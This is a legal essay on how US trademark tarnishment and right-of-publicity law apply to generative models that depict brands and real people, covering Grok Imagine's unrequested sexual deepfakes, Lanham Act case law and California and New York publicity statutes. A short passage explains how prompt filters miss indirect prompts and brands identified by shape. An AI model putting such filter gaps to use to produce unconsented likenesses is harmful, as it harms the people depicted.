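# Trademark tarnishment and the right of publicity as limits on what generative models depict

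## The two rights and what real protection would require

Trademark tarnishment and the right of publicity are claims in United States law that let a company or a person object to a depiction without owning the copyright in it. Tarnishment occurs when a similar mark creates an association that harms a famous brand's reputation. The right of publicity is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. Courts and legislatures developed both largely with advertising and merchandise in mind. Generative models, which turn a written prompt into a picture or video within seconds, now let anyone put a famous brand or a living person into a sexual, violent or political scene. The companies that run these models have to decide which such requests to refuse.

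In August 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image generator to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The Independent soon found Grok-generated pictures on X of Mickey Mouse carrying a gun or surrounded by corpses, and Cyber Daily described one of Ronald McDonald, the fast-food mascot, splattered with blood and holding an assault rifle. The Guardian reported that most rival generators, including ChatGPT, declined prompts for copyrighted characters at the time.

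The second case came a year later, with Grok Imagine, a video tool that offered a preset named "Spicy". Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, recounts a test in which the trade paper Deadline entered the prompt "Scarlett Johansson walks the red carpet". The resulting clip showed the actress lifting her dress to reveal her underwear, though the service blocked some attempts. The preset added the sexual content, which the prompt had not requested. The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) reports that the tool produced topless videos of Swift the first time the reporter used it, again without a request for nudity. Another company has also drawn complaints. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* reports that in February 2026 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA accused ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 of disregarding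 "basic principles of consent".

### Trademarks, confusion and tarnishment

A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that identifies the company behind a product. Protection can extend to trade dress, the distinctive look of a product or its packaging, such as the contour of the Coca-Cola bottle. The ordinary claim is infringement, which means using the mark, or something close to it, in a way likely to mislead buyers about who made or approved the goods. If a soft-drink maker printed Ronald McDonald on its cans, shoppers might well assume a partnership. Few people who see the blood-splattered Ronald will think McDonald's commissioned it, so infringement is a poor fit for that image.

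A dilution claim does not require buyers to be confused. Dilution is the weakening of a famous mark, meaning one that the general public widely recognises, and US law protects only famous marks against it. A regional brewery therefore has no dilution claim, however ugly the picture of its logo. One form of dilution is blurring, which makes a mark less distinctive. If a piano maker sold "McDonald's" pianos, nobody would be misled about hamburgers, but people would associate the name a little less strongly with one company. The other form is tarnishment, in which people still associate the mark with the company but also with something repellent. The theory is that a viewer who sees a brand's mascot in a massacre will feel some of the revulsion towards the brand. This is an empirical claim about psychology and could be false.

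Cartoon characters complicate matters because they usually fall under both copyright and trademark law. Copyright protects a drawing of Mickey Mouse as a creative work, and much of the press coverage in 2024 was about copyright. A tarnishment claim would rest on the character's role as a symbol of Disney. Ronald McDonald is a clearer example because the character exists to advertise hamburgers.

### The right of publicity and its neighbours

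*AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* (Geddes, 2024) describes the right of publicity as control over the commercial use of one's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness, under state laws that vary. When Ford used a singer to imitate Bette Midler in its car commercials in the 1980s, Midler sued and won. About half of the states recognise the right, according to a 2009 count cited in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024).

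Three other claims overlap with the right of publicity. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages reputation, but a publicity claim does not depend on falsehood. Privacy law protects a person's dignity and seclusion rather than the commercial value of their identity, which the right of publicity covers. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, so it seldom helps the person pictured.

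What counts as a likeness is not fully settled. Bariach and colleagues conclude from their review of the case law that it depends on whether viewers recognize the person, not on any single physical trait. In one of their examples, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that showed his back tattoo on a model, and the court left it to the jury to decide whether he was identifiable. The model's face was hidden, so software that compares faces could not have matched the image to him.

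### From training data to a posted image

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe the making of an AI image as a supply chain. People create works; others digitise them and compile them into datasets; a developer trains a model on the datasets and may adjust it further; a provider runs the model as a service; a user writes a prompt and receives an output. The provider and developer can then adjust the system based on its outputs. The site where somebody posts the picture is one more link that matters for harm to reputation.

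Logos and faces enter at the training stage. Most of the image generators that researchers have studied are diffusion models. The developer adds random noise to captioned images and trains a network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. Over billions of examples, the network learns to associate words with visual patterns. To produce a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. If the training data included enough captioned pictures of Johansson, the model can use the patterns it learned to draw her in poses that no camera recorded, without needing to paste in a stored photograph.

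*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training images early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose training data is public, needed to imitate a person or an art style. The researchers picked sets of 400 celebrities, politicians or art styles that ranged from rare to very common in that data, generated 1,000 images of each, and scored their resemblance to the real thing. When they sorted the names by frequency, resemblance jumped at a point between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject. The method assumes that a model learns about as much from one person's pictures as from another's, and the models are now old, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. It still explains why famous people are most exposed, since they are the most likely to have enough images in the training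 data.

Image models also reproduce brands. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a second AI model recognised the intended brand in generated images, for twelve brands including Nike, Apple and McDonald's. The share rose from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, to about 0.74 for FLUX.1, the 2024 model family behind Grok's first image generator. Some prompts named no brand and asked only for something like a German car. The researchers discarded prompts whose trial images showed no brand, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often brands appear in everyday use. The judging model also detected brands in about a fifth of unbranded pictures, but the gap between old and new models is still wide.

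Image models rarely copy training images exactly. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests, found no clear pixel-for-pixel memorisation in image models, yet all six that it examined tended to reproduce the Getty Images watermark. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that memorised images are seldom reproduced pixel for pixel, and that repetition in the training data is an important cause of memorisation. The difference between a copy and a loose resemblance can decide a copyright case, but it matters less for these two rights because a mark or a face only has to be recognisable.

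A company can intervene at several points along this chain. It can keep pictures out of the training data, but it would have to do so in advance for every brand and every person, and logos appear in the background of many ordinary photographs. It can also try to erase a brand from the finished model, which is called unlearning. Malarz and colleagues tried a range of unlearning methods and found that most either left the brand visible or ruined the picture. One method removed every trace of the brands from Stable Diffusion XL, but by their measure the resulting images no longer resembled the originals at all.

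The remaining option is output filters, which check the prompt or the finished output and block or change a generation. A prompt filter checks only words. It can block "Ronald McDonald", but "German car" contains no brand name to block, and a filter for sexual terms would pass the Johansson prompt. A check on the finished picture can catch both cases if it recognises what the picture shows. A logo detector may not be enough. When the same researchers digitally removed the badge from 99 generated pictures of BMWs, their judging model still identified every car from its grille and shape.

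Clean training data would not protect people whose photographs are uploaded to a "nudify" app. As Bariach and colleagues point out, the model needs no prior knowledge of the victim, because the user supplies the face. OpenAI's video service Sora, which closed in April 2026 according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, required users to attest that the people in uploaded photographs had consented, and then applied stricter guardrails to the result, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*.

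### Who might be sued

The four candidates are the developer that trained the model, the provider that runs it as a service, the user who wrote the prompt, and the site where the picture appears. One company may fill several roles. In the Mickey Mouse case, the startup Black Forest Labs was the developer and xAI was the provider (Axios, *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits*, 2024), while the pictures spread on X. Meta was both provider and site when chatbots on its platforms impersonated Taylor Swift, Johansson and others without permission and produced intimate images of them (Reuters, *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*).

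Existing law often applies most easily to the user, at least when the user is a business. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* concerns a woman who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for an underwear company, EBY. She alleges that the company used AI to make a partly nude video of her and posted it, which would be a use of her likeness to promote its goods. But most users are anonymous, scattered and without much money, which is why, as Geddes observes of copyright, rights holders would rather sue the AI company. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports one such suit, in which the plaintiffs allege that tools from Stability AI and SpaceXAI (xAI's present name) were used to make sexual images of them as children.

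AI companies may answer that they only sell a tool, an argument that makers of video recorders used successfully about home taping. Geddes thinks the argument is weaker for an AI provider, which keeps control of its model after the sale and can block some uses while permitting others. This objection applies less to a developer that releases a model for download, since users can then run it without any provider's filters. Sites have a separate defence in section 230, the federal statute that shields them from most liability for what users post. The statute makes an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether that exception covers state publicity rights.

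### Four questions

A right that looks strong in a statute can still fail to protect the mascot or the actress. It protects them against a given depiction only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. **Does the rule cover the depiction?** Companies would like to control far more than the law gives them. Apple reportedly does not let film villains use its products, but a policy of that kind is no law against pictures of hackers with MacBooks. Publicity law has gaps of its own. Geddes doubts that Donald Trump or Pope Francis could sue over the well-known fake pictures of an arrest and a puffer jacket, because many states require commercial use and the First Amendment would probably protect the images as expression. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark that translates legal rights into rules for models, is narrow in the same way. Its rules on legal rights forbid using logos to imply affiliation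 and using a likeness to sell goods without consent, while allowing news and commentary. Neither prohibition describes an armed Ronald McDonald.

2. **Does it reach the company that runs the model?** Someone who makes a sick joke for friends is not trading in anything. The provider is: xAI sold access to Grok Imagine through a $30 subscription. A plaintiff will say that people pay partly because the tool draws celebrities and brands, the company will say that it sells a general instrument, and much turns on which account a court accepts. If the company is right, the two claims catch advertisers such as EBY and leave the maker of the tool alone.

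3. **Can anyone prove the required use or harm?** Tarnishment concerns a mark's reputation, and a publicity claim usually concerns the commercial value of an identity. Bariach and colleagues hold that reputational harm arises when people distribute an image, whereas some sexual harms arise as soon as it exists. A clip of Johansson that never leaves one subscriber's phone may wrong her and still leave no damage to her market value that a court could measure.

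4. **Does the remedy come soon enough, and cost enough, to change conduct?** A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop or to repair the harm. It can also award money: compensatory damages for loss, punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, or nominal damages where the plaintiff suffered a wrong but no actual harm. The definitions come from Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Time is the first difficulty. By Musk's count Grok Imagine produced more than 34 million images within two days of its release, and publicity law has no equivalent of the notice that copyright owners send to have material taken down. When an AI-made song imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, their label reportedly got it removed by pointing to an unauthorised sample in the recording. Money is the other difficulty. Copyright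 law sets damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and Geddes expects the largest awards against AI companies to come from there. When Atkinson and Morrison tallied the claims in 29 lawsuits against AI companies, neither dilution nor the right of publicity was among the seven most frequent.

The fourth question is also about cause, which is easy to get wrong. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* describes how users of OpenAI's Sora 2 first made videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform but, eight days after launch, were refused even public-domain characters. Journalists had complained by then, and apparently rights holders had too, but eight days is far too short for a court to have ruled. A company may add a filter partly because it fears a lawsuit or because of bad publicity, and the filter alone does not show which.

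## What US trademark law says about tarnishing depictions

The federal rule against tarnishment is in one subsection of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. Congress created the claim in 1996 and rewrote it in 2006. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the owner of a famous mark obtain an injunction against anyone who starts to use "a mark or trade name in commerce" after the owner's mark became famous, if that use is likely to tarnish it. The owner does not have to prove competition or economic injury, but must prove fame, use in commerce, an association that arises from the marks' similarity, and likely harm to the famous mark's reputation.

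### The elements of the claim

To decide whether a mark is famous, courts weigh advertising, sales, actual recognition and registration. Judges describe a famous mark as a "household name", and fame within a niche does not count. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also required owners to prove fame for each mark separately in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties*. Jack Daniel's had shown that its name and its registered trade dress were famous, partly with internal figures showing brand awareness of around 98%, but it could not rely on that fame for "Old No. 7", a trademark on the same label. By the same logic, a drinks company would have to prove that the public knows its mascot, even if its cola sells well.

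The defendant must also have used a mark in commerce, which *15 U.S.C. § 1127* defines as "bona fide use of a mark in the ordinary course of trade". It is unclear whether the defendant must also use the image as its own brand. The dilution provision compares two marks, so a picture of Ronald McDonald with a rifle, which is not a brand for anything, may fall outside it. But the statute also exempts certain uses "other than as a designation of source", meaning uses that do not tell buyers who made a product. Congress would hardly have needed that exception if the claim covered only brand names. For ordinary infringement, Barrett (2008) argues from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress kept an older common-law rule under which only use as a trademark counts.

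Association is the easiest element to prove against a generated image, since the user typed the brand's name to get the brand. Harm to reputation is much harder to prove. Since 2006 the owner has needed to show only that harm is likely, but an association with something unpleasant is not enough, because a customer may make the connection and think no less of the brand. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, made this point in a case that Starbucks brought over a coffee called "Charbucks".

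Three exclusions then remove much of what remains:

- Fair use covers naming a brand in order to refer to it, comparative advertising, and parody, criticism or comment aimed at the brand's owner or its goods. It does not cover anyone who uses the famous mark as a brand for their own goods. The exclusion extends to "facilitation of such fair use", a phrase that could matter to a company whose model draws parodies on request.
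- News reporting and news commentary are exempt in all forms.
- So is "any noncommercial use of a mark".

In First Amendment law, commercial speech is roughly speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement, so a novel on sale for $20 is noncommercial. A use can therefore be both "in commerce" and "noncommercial", as films and magazines often are. Lisa Ramsey, a trademark scholar, points out in *Resolving Conflicts Between Trademark and Free Speech Rights* that the Supreme Court has not decided how far the noncommercial-use exclusion reaches when a work mixes selling with expression.

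An owner who meets all of these requirements normally gets an injunction and no money. The owner can get the defendant's profits, damages and the destruction of the offending goods only if the defendant "willfully intended to harm the reputation of the famous mark". These remedies are easier to get for blurring, where the owner has to show a wilful intent to trade on the mark's recognition. Someone who sells rude T-shirts of a mascot because people like the mascot may well have that intent, but they probably don't want to damage the brand, so the owner would get no money for tarnishment.

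### Sexual, violent and political cases

Many of the best-known cases predate the 2006 text, and several rest on confusion or on state dilution laws. They show how judges react to foul or hostile uses of a brand, but they do not settle how the current statute applies to such uses.

Trademark owners have won their clearest victories against sexual uses of their marks. In 1979 the Second Circuit upheld an order against *Debbie Does Dallas*, a pornographic film in which an actress wears a close copy of the Dallas Cowboys Cheerleaders' uniform. The court relied heavily on the risk that the public would think the team had approved the film, whose advertising billed the star as a former cheerleader. The Ninth Circuit still cites the trial court's decision as an example of a pornographic context that may tarnish a mark.

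Victoria's Secret won a tarnishment claim after a twelve-year case against Victor and Cathy Moseley, whose Kentucky shop, Victor's Little Secret, sold lingerie alongside sex toys and adult videos. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that Victoria's Secret had to prove actual dilution, but Congress overrode that requirement in 2006. The Sixth Circuit then held in 2010 that a name that evokes a famous mark is presumed to tarnish it when used to sell sex-related goods. The Moseleys offered no evidence to rebut the presumption and lost.

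L.L. Bean, the outdoor clothing retailer, lost a tarnishment case over far more explicit material. In 1984 the magazine *High Society* printed "L.L. Beam's Back-To-School-Sex-Catalog", two pages of nude models with mock products. A trial judge found tarnishment under Maine's dilution law, but the First Circuit reversed in 1987 in *L.L. Bean v. Drake Publishers* because the magazine had used the name in an editorial parody and had not sold any goods under it. The Moseleys, by contrast, had put the disputed name on a shop, and that difference mattered more than how obscene the material was.

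The leading case on drug references concerns a poster that copied Coca-Cola's red and white lettering to read "Enjoy Cocaine". In 1972 a federal court in New York ordered the publisher, Gemini Rising, to stop selling it, partly because some people might blame Coca-Cola for it. In 2012 a court in Virginia found that cigarettes sold as "Newprot", which may have contained synthetic marijuana, probably tarnished the Newport brand.

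The nearest precedent for violence is *Mutual of Omaha v. Novak* (1987). Franklyn Novak, who opposed the nuclear arms race, sold T-shirts and mugs showing an emaciated head in a feathered headdress, modelled on the insurer's logo, with the words "Mutant of Omaha" and "Nuclear Holocaust Insurance". The Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction because of likely confusion, relying partly on a survey in which about one person in ten thought the insurer went along with the products. The court did not find tarnishment, and the order left Novak free to make the same joke in a book, magazine or film.

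Political speakers have generally won. Ralph Nader's 2000 presidential campaign copied MasterCard's "Priceless" advertisements to attack the influence of money on the other candidates. MasterCard argued that the campaign's ad was commercial because it brought in donations. The court rejected this argument in 2004 because it would make all campaign speech commercial. In *Smith v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2008), Charles Smith had sold shirts with the slogans "Walocaust" and "Wal-Qaeda", which compared the retailer to the Nazis and to a terrorist group. A federal court in Georgia ruled against Walmart, treating the designs as noncommercial parody even though Smith charged for the shirts.

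### Bad Spaniels

The most important modern case began in 2014 over a squeaky dog toy that VIP Products shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle. VIP called the toy "Bad Spaniels", replaced "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet", and listed the contents as "43% poo by vol." Jack Daniel's claimed confusion and tarnishment. It won at trial but lost in the Ninth Circuit, which held in 2020 that the joke made the use noncommercial.

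The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023). The fair-use exclusion protects parody unless the parodist uses the mark as a brand, and that limit would have no effect if every parody also counted as noncommercial. VIP had claimed to own the "Bad Spaniels" trademark, so neither exclusion could protect it. The Court also refused to apply the *Rogers* test, which lets makers of films, songs and other expressive works defeat many infringement claims early. It did not decide whether the test is valid in other cases.

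Ramsey thinks the Court misread the dilution provision, because Congress wrote the limit on brand use into the fair-use exclusion but not the noncommercial-use exclusion, perhaps as a "belt and suspenders" approach to protecting speech. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC*, makes a similar criticism. But the decision is narrow and affects people who adopt an altered mark as their own brand. Ramsey finds nothing in it to suggest that a joke on the front of a T-shirt is a brand merely because somebody sells the shirt. Most generated pictures are even less likely to count as anyone's brand.

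The case went back to Arizona. In January 2025 the trial judge found that confusion was unlikely but held that the toy tarnished the whiskey, and barred VIP from selling the toy. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August 2026 and directed judgment for VIP.

The court first separated the marks. It disregarded "Old No. 2" because Jack Daniel's had not proved "Old No. 7" famous. It also disregarded the "43% poo" line because the statement of alcohol content on the real bottle is not a trademark. That left the name "Bad Spaniels" and the look of the bottle, and Jack Daniel's had conceded that the name does not itself refer to excrement. In *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs*, Tushnet (2026), who represented a group of law professors in the case, reads the protected look as the bottle's shape and general colours without the printed words.

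The court accepted that an innocent-looking mark can tarnish through its context, for example when it appears on a pornographic, illegal or poor-quality product. The evidence of harm came from Itamar Simonson, an expert on consumer psychology. He relied on the associative network model, in which a brand is a node in memory linked to words, images and feelings. On this account, the toy adds defecation to the network around Jack Daniel's, and research shows that people feel disgust when they connect food or drink with faeces. Simonson agreed that nobody would think the whiskey contained faeces.

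The judges faulted Simonson for not studying the toy itself and for relying on research about food and drink. They called it "pure conjecture" to assume that a dog toy provokes the same disgust. Simonson's model also did not account for the parody. The court reasoned that people are likely to recognize an obvious parody and less likely to hold it against the brand. Researchers have since tested the underlying psychology more directly.

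Jeff Wakolbinger, a trademark lawyer, thinks the ruling "makes dilution by tarnishment a very difficult claim to prove", according to BCLP's *Jeff Wakolbinger shares insights on Ninth Circuit case with World Trademark Review*. The ruling matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of the large developers are based. His view seems right for jokes but less certain for pornography. The court did not hold that every plaintiff needs a survey or an expert. Jack Daniel's had relied on an expert and had conceded that its opponent's marks were clean on their face. The owner of a mascot shown in an explicit scene would not concede that, and in the Sixth Circuit it could still invoke the presumption from the Victoria's Secret case.

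*It's Time for the Ninth Circuit to Rein In the Rogers Test—Again* (Hartline, 2026) discusses *Pepperdine University v. Netflix*, which has brought the dispute over *Rogers* and the boundary between trademarks and free speech back before that court. A broad ruling for Netflix would help people who make films with AI tools defend against claims of confusion, but it would not directly change the dilution statute.

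### Is a ban on tarnishment constitutional?

VIP also made an argument that could have ended tarnishment claims altogether. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), a case about the Asian American rock band The Slants, the Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering disparaging trademarks. Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, it struck down the bar on "immoral or scandalous" marks. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Finds Bar on Scandalous or Immoral Trademarks Unconstitutional* (2019), the Court held in *Brunetti* that a bar on registration is unconstitutional if it depends on viewpoint, and that this one did.

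Ramsey argues that the tarnishment provision has the same defect, because it too applies to offensive expression. Suppose two companies adopt altered versions of a famous logo, one flattering and one disgusting. Only the disgusting version can harm the mark's reputation, so only the company using it faces a tarnishment claim. Tarnishment law is also harsher than a refusal to register a mark. The Slants could perform under their name without a registration, but an injunction would stop the company from using its logo at all.

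Defenders can reply that the law already excludes news, comment and noncommercial speech, and that governments have more room to regulate what is left. They can also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, which gave no special First Amendment protection to marks used as brands. But the Court was explaining why the law may stop sellers from misleading buyers about who made a product, and tarnishment misleads nobody. In *Tam*, four justices also thought the disparagement rule would fail even under the looser test for commercial speech. *Vidal v. Elster* (2024) helps the defenders only modestly. The Court upheld a rule against registering a living person's name without consent, but it first found that the rule did not depend on viewpoint.

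The courts in the Bad Spaniels case have not resolved this serious challenge to the provision, which remains in force for now. The federal government intervened to defend the statute. The trial judge held that VIP had waived the argument by not raising it in its original pleadings, and the Ninth Circuit declined to reach it because VIP had already won on other grounds. A court will usually reach the question only when a defendant has lost under the statute, and defendants whose jokes are sympathetic tend to win before that point.

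### One mascot, three pictures

Suppose a cola called Zap is as well known as Pepsi and has a cartoon otter, Captain Zap, as its mascot. Surveys show that most Americans recognise the otter on its own, so it is a famous mark. A user asks an image generator for three pictures: the otter in a pornographic scene, the otter shooting into a crowd, and the otter at a rally with a placard for a presidential candidate. The likeness is nearly perfect in all three. Fame and similarity are settled, and everything else depends on what the user does with the pictures.

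| What the user does | Pornographic picture | Violent picture | Campaign picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it private | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Posts it as satire, with nothing for sale | Claim very likely fails | Claim very likely fails | Claim very likely fails |
| Prints it on T-shirts as decoration | Uncertain | Weak | Weak for tarnishment, better for confusion |
| Uses it as the logo of a product line | Strong | Possible with specific proof of harm | Uncertain for tarnishment, better for confusion |

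While the pictures stay on the user's phone, there is no use in commerce, and the public cannot form an association. The statute gives Zap's managers no claim against the user, even if they find the first picture revolting.

Posting the pictures makes an association possible and makes the exclusions relevant. If the violent picture carries a caption about what Zap's sugar does to children, it comments on the brand and qualifies as parody or criticism. The campaign picture uses the otter to make a point about a candidate, not about cola, and the parody exclusion covers only comment on the mark's owner or its goods. The user would have to rely on the exclusion for noncommercial use, as Nader's campaign could. That exclusion also protects the pornographic picture, even if it has no satirical point, provided the user isn't advertising anything with it.

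Zap first has a serious claim when the image appears on goods for sale. Its claim is strongest against a seller who uses the pornographic otter as the logo for a line of sex toys. That seller is using the image as a brand, which rules out the parody exclusion and, if the image is a parody, the noncommercial exclusion too. Sex toys are also the kind of product that troubled the Sixth Circuit. If the seller only prints the picture on the front of a T-shirt, *Smith v. Wal-Mart* supports the defence that the shirt is expression, though a court might still see it as merchandise that sells because of the otter.

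The violent picture on a shirt is a weaker case. Zap would need evidence that this image makes people think worse of the drink, and a buyer who finds an otter with a machine gun funny is evidence of the opposite. The harm from the campaign picture is hard even to identify, because the candidate's supporters may like Zap more for it. Zap would have a better complaint that shoppers will think it has endorsed the candidate, but that is a claim of confusion about sponsorship, which falls under a different subsection of the statute.

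If Zap won any of these cases, the court could order the seller to stop. Zap would get money for tarnishment only if it proved that the seller intended to hurt Zap's reputation.

### The company that runs the model

Zap would rather sue the model's provider than an individual who prints Captain Zap, the otter, on T-shirts. Zap would have to show that charging for a service that draws the otter counts as using it in the ordinary course of trade.

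The trademark owner's best precedent is the Second Circuit's *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009). Google had recommended and sold the name of Rescuecom, a computer repair company, to advertisers as a search term that would trigger their advertisements. A trial court dismissed the suit because it found that this was not a use in commerce. The appeals court revived the suit without deciding whether Rescuecom could prove the rest of its claims. An image service that suggests "Captain Zap at the beach" as a prompt, or puts the character on its sign-up page, is doing something quite similar.

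A provider that does neither has good arguments that it does not use the mark in commerce. For services, the statutory definition covers marks that a company uses or displays in selling or advertising the service. The provider advertises an image generator under its own name, and the otter appears only after a user asks for it. In *Rescuecom* the Second Circuit distinguished an earlier case about pop-up advertisements, in which a software company kept web addresses in an internal directory and did not sell them to advertisers. What a model has learned about Captain Zap is closer to that directory than to Google's list of terms for sale.

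Payment does not settle whether the use is "noncommercial" either. *High Society* was sold for money, and its publisher still won. The provider can say that it sells pictures as a magazine does, and that each picture is expression whatever the subscription costs. Zap would answer that a magazine's editors choose what to print, whereas a machine that draws whatever customers order is closer to a print shop. That is a fair point, but it may not help Zap much. The customer is then the speaker, and the statute also exempts anyone who facilitates a customer's fair use.

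Zap could argue instead that the provider contributed to a user's wrong. Since 1982, the Supreme Court has imposed this liability in infringement cases on a company that keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. But the user must have broken the law, and a user who keeps the picture or posts it as a joke has not. The theory fits a provider that continues to serve the sex-toy seller after Zap has complained about the seller by name.

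Selling a generation service is trade, but the sale alone probably does not make every mascot the model draws a commercial use of the mark. That changes if the provider promotes the service with the character or builds a preset around it. Getty Images has raised a similar question against Stability AI over watermarks in generated pictures. Even a provider that lost would probably owe Zap nothing for tarnishment, since a company that lets people draw a popular otter has no evident wish to damage the otter's reputation. The court could still order the provider to stop, and it would then need an output filter that recognises Captain Zap.

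## What right-of-publicity law says about depictions of real people

About 36 states recognise the right of publicity by statute, common law (rules that judges develop case by case) or both, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023). Most of the others have a similar privacy claim. The laws of California and New York are especially influential because so many actors, musicians and advertisers work there.

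### The claims in California and New York

California recognizes two right-of-publicity claims. Under the common law, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained an advantage from it, "commercially or otherwise", and caused injury. A claim under Civil Code section 3344 also requires that the use be knowing and directly connected to a commercial purpose, as Judge Bybee explained in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013). The statute, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344* reproduces, covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. It applies when someone uses one of these "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", or to advertise or sell something.

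A plaintiff who wins under section 3344 gets $750 or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from the use. To establish those profits, the plaintiff has to prove only gross revenue, and the defendant has to prove its expenses. The court may also award punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, which is a risk for anyone considering suing a large company. Since January 2026, a defendant ordered by a court to take down a likeness normally has two business days to comply, but this deadline doesn't shorten the time it takes to get the order.

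New York's law began with a lawsuit by a private person, a young woman named Abigail Roberson. A flour company had printed her portrait on advertising posters without asking her, and she said the shock had put her in bed under a doctor's care. The state's highest court rejected her suit in 1902. Rosenthal and Werbin describe the outcry that followed and the statute the legislature passed in 1903, which is now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. The Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law* explains that section 50 makes such unauthorized use a misdemeanour and section 51 lets the victim sue.

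Section 51 of New York's law, listed by the New York State Senate as *Action for injunction and for damages*, currently lets a person sue over the use, without their written consent, of their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of ...". The court can stop the use and award damages, and the jury may add punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly. The section sets no minimum award. New York Appellate Digest (2020) reports an appeals court's ruling that the right is "exclusively statutory", so there is no common-law claim.

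### Why a degrading picture is not enough

Neither state requires the plaintiff to prove that the picture is degrading. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the leading Supreme Court decision on the right, a television station had filmed and broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. The Court let him sue because the station had taken what he sold. It compared the right to patents and copyrights and described the state's interest as "having little to do with protecting feelings or reputation", a passage quoted in Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*.

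California's Supreme Court went further in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), where Justice Mosk called the right "essentially an economic right" and "not a right of censorship". He worried that celebrities would otherwise use it to suppress unflattering comment that they could not stop by suing for defamation. So a soft drink advertisement clearly violates the right if it shows a fake of an actor holding the drink, even a flattering one, but a vicious fake that somebody posts as a joke usually does not.

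Humiliation can still raise the damages once a plaintiff has proved commercial use. The singer Tom Waits believed musicians should never do commercials, according to WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (2007). When the snack company Frito-Lay hired an imitator of his gravelly voice for a radio advertisement, he sued and won. The jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation for the imitation, more than half of it for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings.

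### Voices, robots and other reminders

Waits relied on Bette Midler's earlier case against Ford. Ford's advertising agency had asked her manager whether she would sing in a commercial, and he refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, so copyright was not an obstacle.

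In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Judge Noonan held that an advertiser commits a common-law wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Section 3344 did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial belonged to Hedwig, her imitator, and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. An AI voice clone is arguably like Hedwig's performance, since it imitates a voice without playing a recording of it.

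Four years later the same court extended the idea to a robot. Samsung had advertised video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The show's hostess, Vanna White, had not agreed to this. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Goodwin held that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that Samsung might still have appropriated her identity under the common law. He reasoned that if the law forbade only a fixed list of methods, advertisers would find one that wasn't on it. Judge Alarcon dissented because he could find no California decision that went so far. His objection has force, because on Goodwin's approach a celebrity may have a claim over almost anything that reminds people of her.

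The University of Oregon's *J385*, a set of course notes, lists awards of $400,000 for Midler, $403,000 for White and a total of $2.6 million for Waits, most of it in punitive damages. All three cases involved advertisements. Under these rulings, a company can be liable for using someone's identity without naming them, so a prompt filter that only blocks celebrities' names would not remove the legal risk from a fake advertisement.

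New York courts have been less generous to plaintiffs. Karen Gravano, a reality-television personality, and the actress Lindsay Lohan sued over characters in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that they said were based on them. They lost in an intermediate court, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Alleged Depictions of Plaintiffs in a Video Game*, partly because the game had not used their names or pictures. The state's highest court upheld the result in 2018 but accepted that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" if people recognise the person. Lohan lost there because the character could have been any young woman at the beach, which would not be true of a photorealistic AI image of her.

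### The transformative use test

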